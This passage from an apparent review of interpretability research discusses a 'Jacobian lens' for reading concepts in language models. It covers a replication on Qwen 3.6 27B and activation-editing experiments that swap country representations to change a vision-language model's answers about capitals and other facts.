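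Dehaene and Naccache also point out that the brain keeps workspace contents active through feedback loops, which a transformer's forward pass lacks. One of the further tests they proposed was based on trace conditioning, in which a person or animal learns to link two stimuli separated by a delay. According to global workspace theory, bridging the delay requires conscious access. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic suggested an equivalent for Claude. The model reads sequences in which the first word determines the last, so that a sequence starting with "violin" always ends with "river", with a varying number of other words between them. In preliminary results, ablating the J-space made the model worse at completing the sequence when there was a gap, but not when the two words were adjacent. This is odd if the J-space is a store that holds items over time, because attention can retrieve "violin" directly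 from its own position however long the gap is. Perhaps the model handles adjacent words as a simple pair and needs the J-space to apply the rule across a gap.

### Replication on an open model

The third commentary includes a replication, for which Nanda and two junior researchers, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, fitted a Jacobian lens to the open model Qwen 3.6 27B using 25 short texts. They had to write new test sets suited to a weaker model.

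| Experiment | Result on Qwen 3.6 27B |
|---|---|
| Swap an item the model is about to name | Weak but positive effect |
| Instruct the model to hold a concept in mind | Moderate success |
| Compare lens vectors between layers | Similar blocks, but less distinct |
| Multilingual prompts | Replicated for readings and swaps |
| Misspelled words | Replicated |
| Word associations | Low scores, but other signs of success |
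| Two-hop questions | Weak effect; swapping the answer always worked better |
| Rhyming poetry and arithmetic | Not replicated |

Nanda concludes that the core claims hold, which seems fair for the existence of readable concepts. The results on reasoning are weaker. If swapping "France" never works better than swapping "Paris", the overlap between their vectors could explain why swapping "France" works at all. Nanda suspects that the questions were too easy and relied on such closely related pairs. He thinks the failures on poetry and arithmetic may come from mistakes in the experiment or from the weaker model. He may be right, but those tasks gave some of the best evidence against overlap in Claude. Wang and Reid's successful swaps on two-hop questions show that changing the intermediate can work on this model, but they don't rule out overlap.

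Qwen has single tokens for Chinese phrases such as "what does it mean". In the replication, Nanda and his collaborators also found these tokens in the lens readings after ambiguous sentences, for example at the line break after what might be a line of verse. Words such as "song" or "poem" appeared shortly afterwards. An English vocabulary might have hidden this pattern. When the researchers pushed activations away from the phrase tokens, the model less often recognised a pun or continued a rhyme. But removing the tokens' directions had little effect, and steering can also harm a model in other ways. If the finding holds up, some of what the lens shows is closer to a decision about how to process a sentence than to a word the model is about to output.

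### The choice of directions and of edit

Huang and Wang give the most direct evidence that the researcher's choices affect the result. They showed Qwen3-VL-8B, a vision-language model, the flags of 50 countries and asked for each country's capital. The country is an unstated intermediate because the prompt shows its flag but doesn't name it.

The directions that stand for a country were chosen in three ways. The narrowest choice was the lens vector for the country's name, and a wider one added vectors for other forms of the name, such as "Canadian". The third used lens vectors from the whole vocabulary that together reconstructed how the activation for one country differed from those for others. For Canada, these included the vector for "maple".

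They also varied the edit. One was the usual swap. Another, which they call subspace replacement, takes the component along the chosen directions from a run on the target flag. If $P$ is the projection onto those directions, and $h^s$ and $h^t$ are the activations for the original and the target flag, the edited activation is

$$h' = (I - P)\,h^s + P\,h^t.$$

In one example, the model saw the Canadian flag, and the researchers changed the country to Australia in two ways: with a swap and with a replacement along reconstructed directions. Both edits changed the model's answer to "Which country is this?". When asked for the capital, the model still answered "Ottawa" after the swap, but it answered "Canberra" after the replacement. Across all pairs, a replacement with only five reconstructed directions per country redirected nearly every answer about the capital, while one with about eight forms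 of the name redirected fewer than half. A third kind of edit, which removed the old country and added an average vector for the new one, became less successful as the set of directions grew.

A failed swap is therefore weak evidence that a model doesn't use an intermediate. The name's direction may be enough to make the model say "Australia" but not enough for the components that look up capitals. A successful swap may not show that the model used the intermediate either. The replacement covers every layer of the language model, and the target run was answering the same question, so that run's activations may already contain "Canberra" in the upper layers. Huang and Wang excluded the names of capitals from the sets, but other directions could carry part of the answer. Taking the donor from a different question, as He and Wu did, would show whether the model itself looked up the capital.

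The same country directions also affected other facts. When the country was changed from Ireland to Tunisia, the answer for the capital became Tunis and the currency code changed from EUR to TND, but the internet domain and calling code didn't change to Tunisia's. Across 51 pairs of countries, the larger reconstructed sets redirected most answers, though calling codes were the least reliable. This is further evidence for a common format, from models that Anthropic didn't train.

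Huang and Wang then tested whether the country component was sufficient and necessary for the right answer. To test sufficiency, they ran each question with a plain grey image, which made the model answer wrongly, and copied in the country component from the run with the flag. With 35 reconstructed directions, this restored the right capital in about 85% of cases. To test necessity, they overwrote the country component in the flag run with the one from the grey image run. The model usually still gave the right answer, and the component was both necessary and sufficient in only 15% of cases.

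An OR gate would produce this result, because another copy of the country would also be enough. The result could also mean that 35 directions don't cover the whole shared representation. Huang and Wang repeated the test with 25 directions on nine models from the Qwen, DeepSeek and Gemma families, and in all three families the country component was necessary less often in larger models. Larger models may have more routes to the same answer, or they may spread the representation of a country over more directions. Editing more directions in each model, with random sets of the same size for comparison, would help distinguish these two explanations. If the country component were still rarely necessary in larger models until the edit covered most of the activation, the case for a narrow bottleneck would be weaker in those models.
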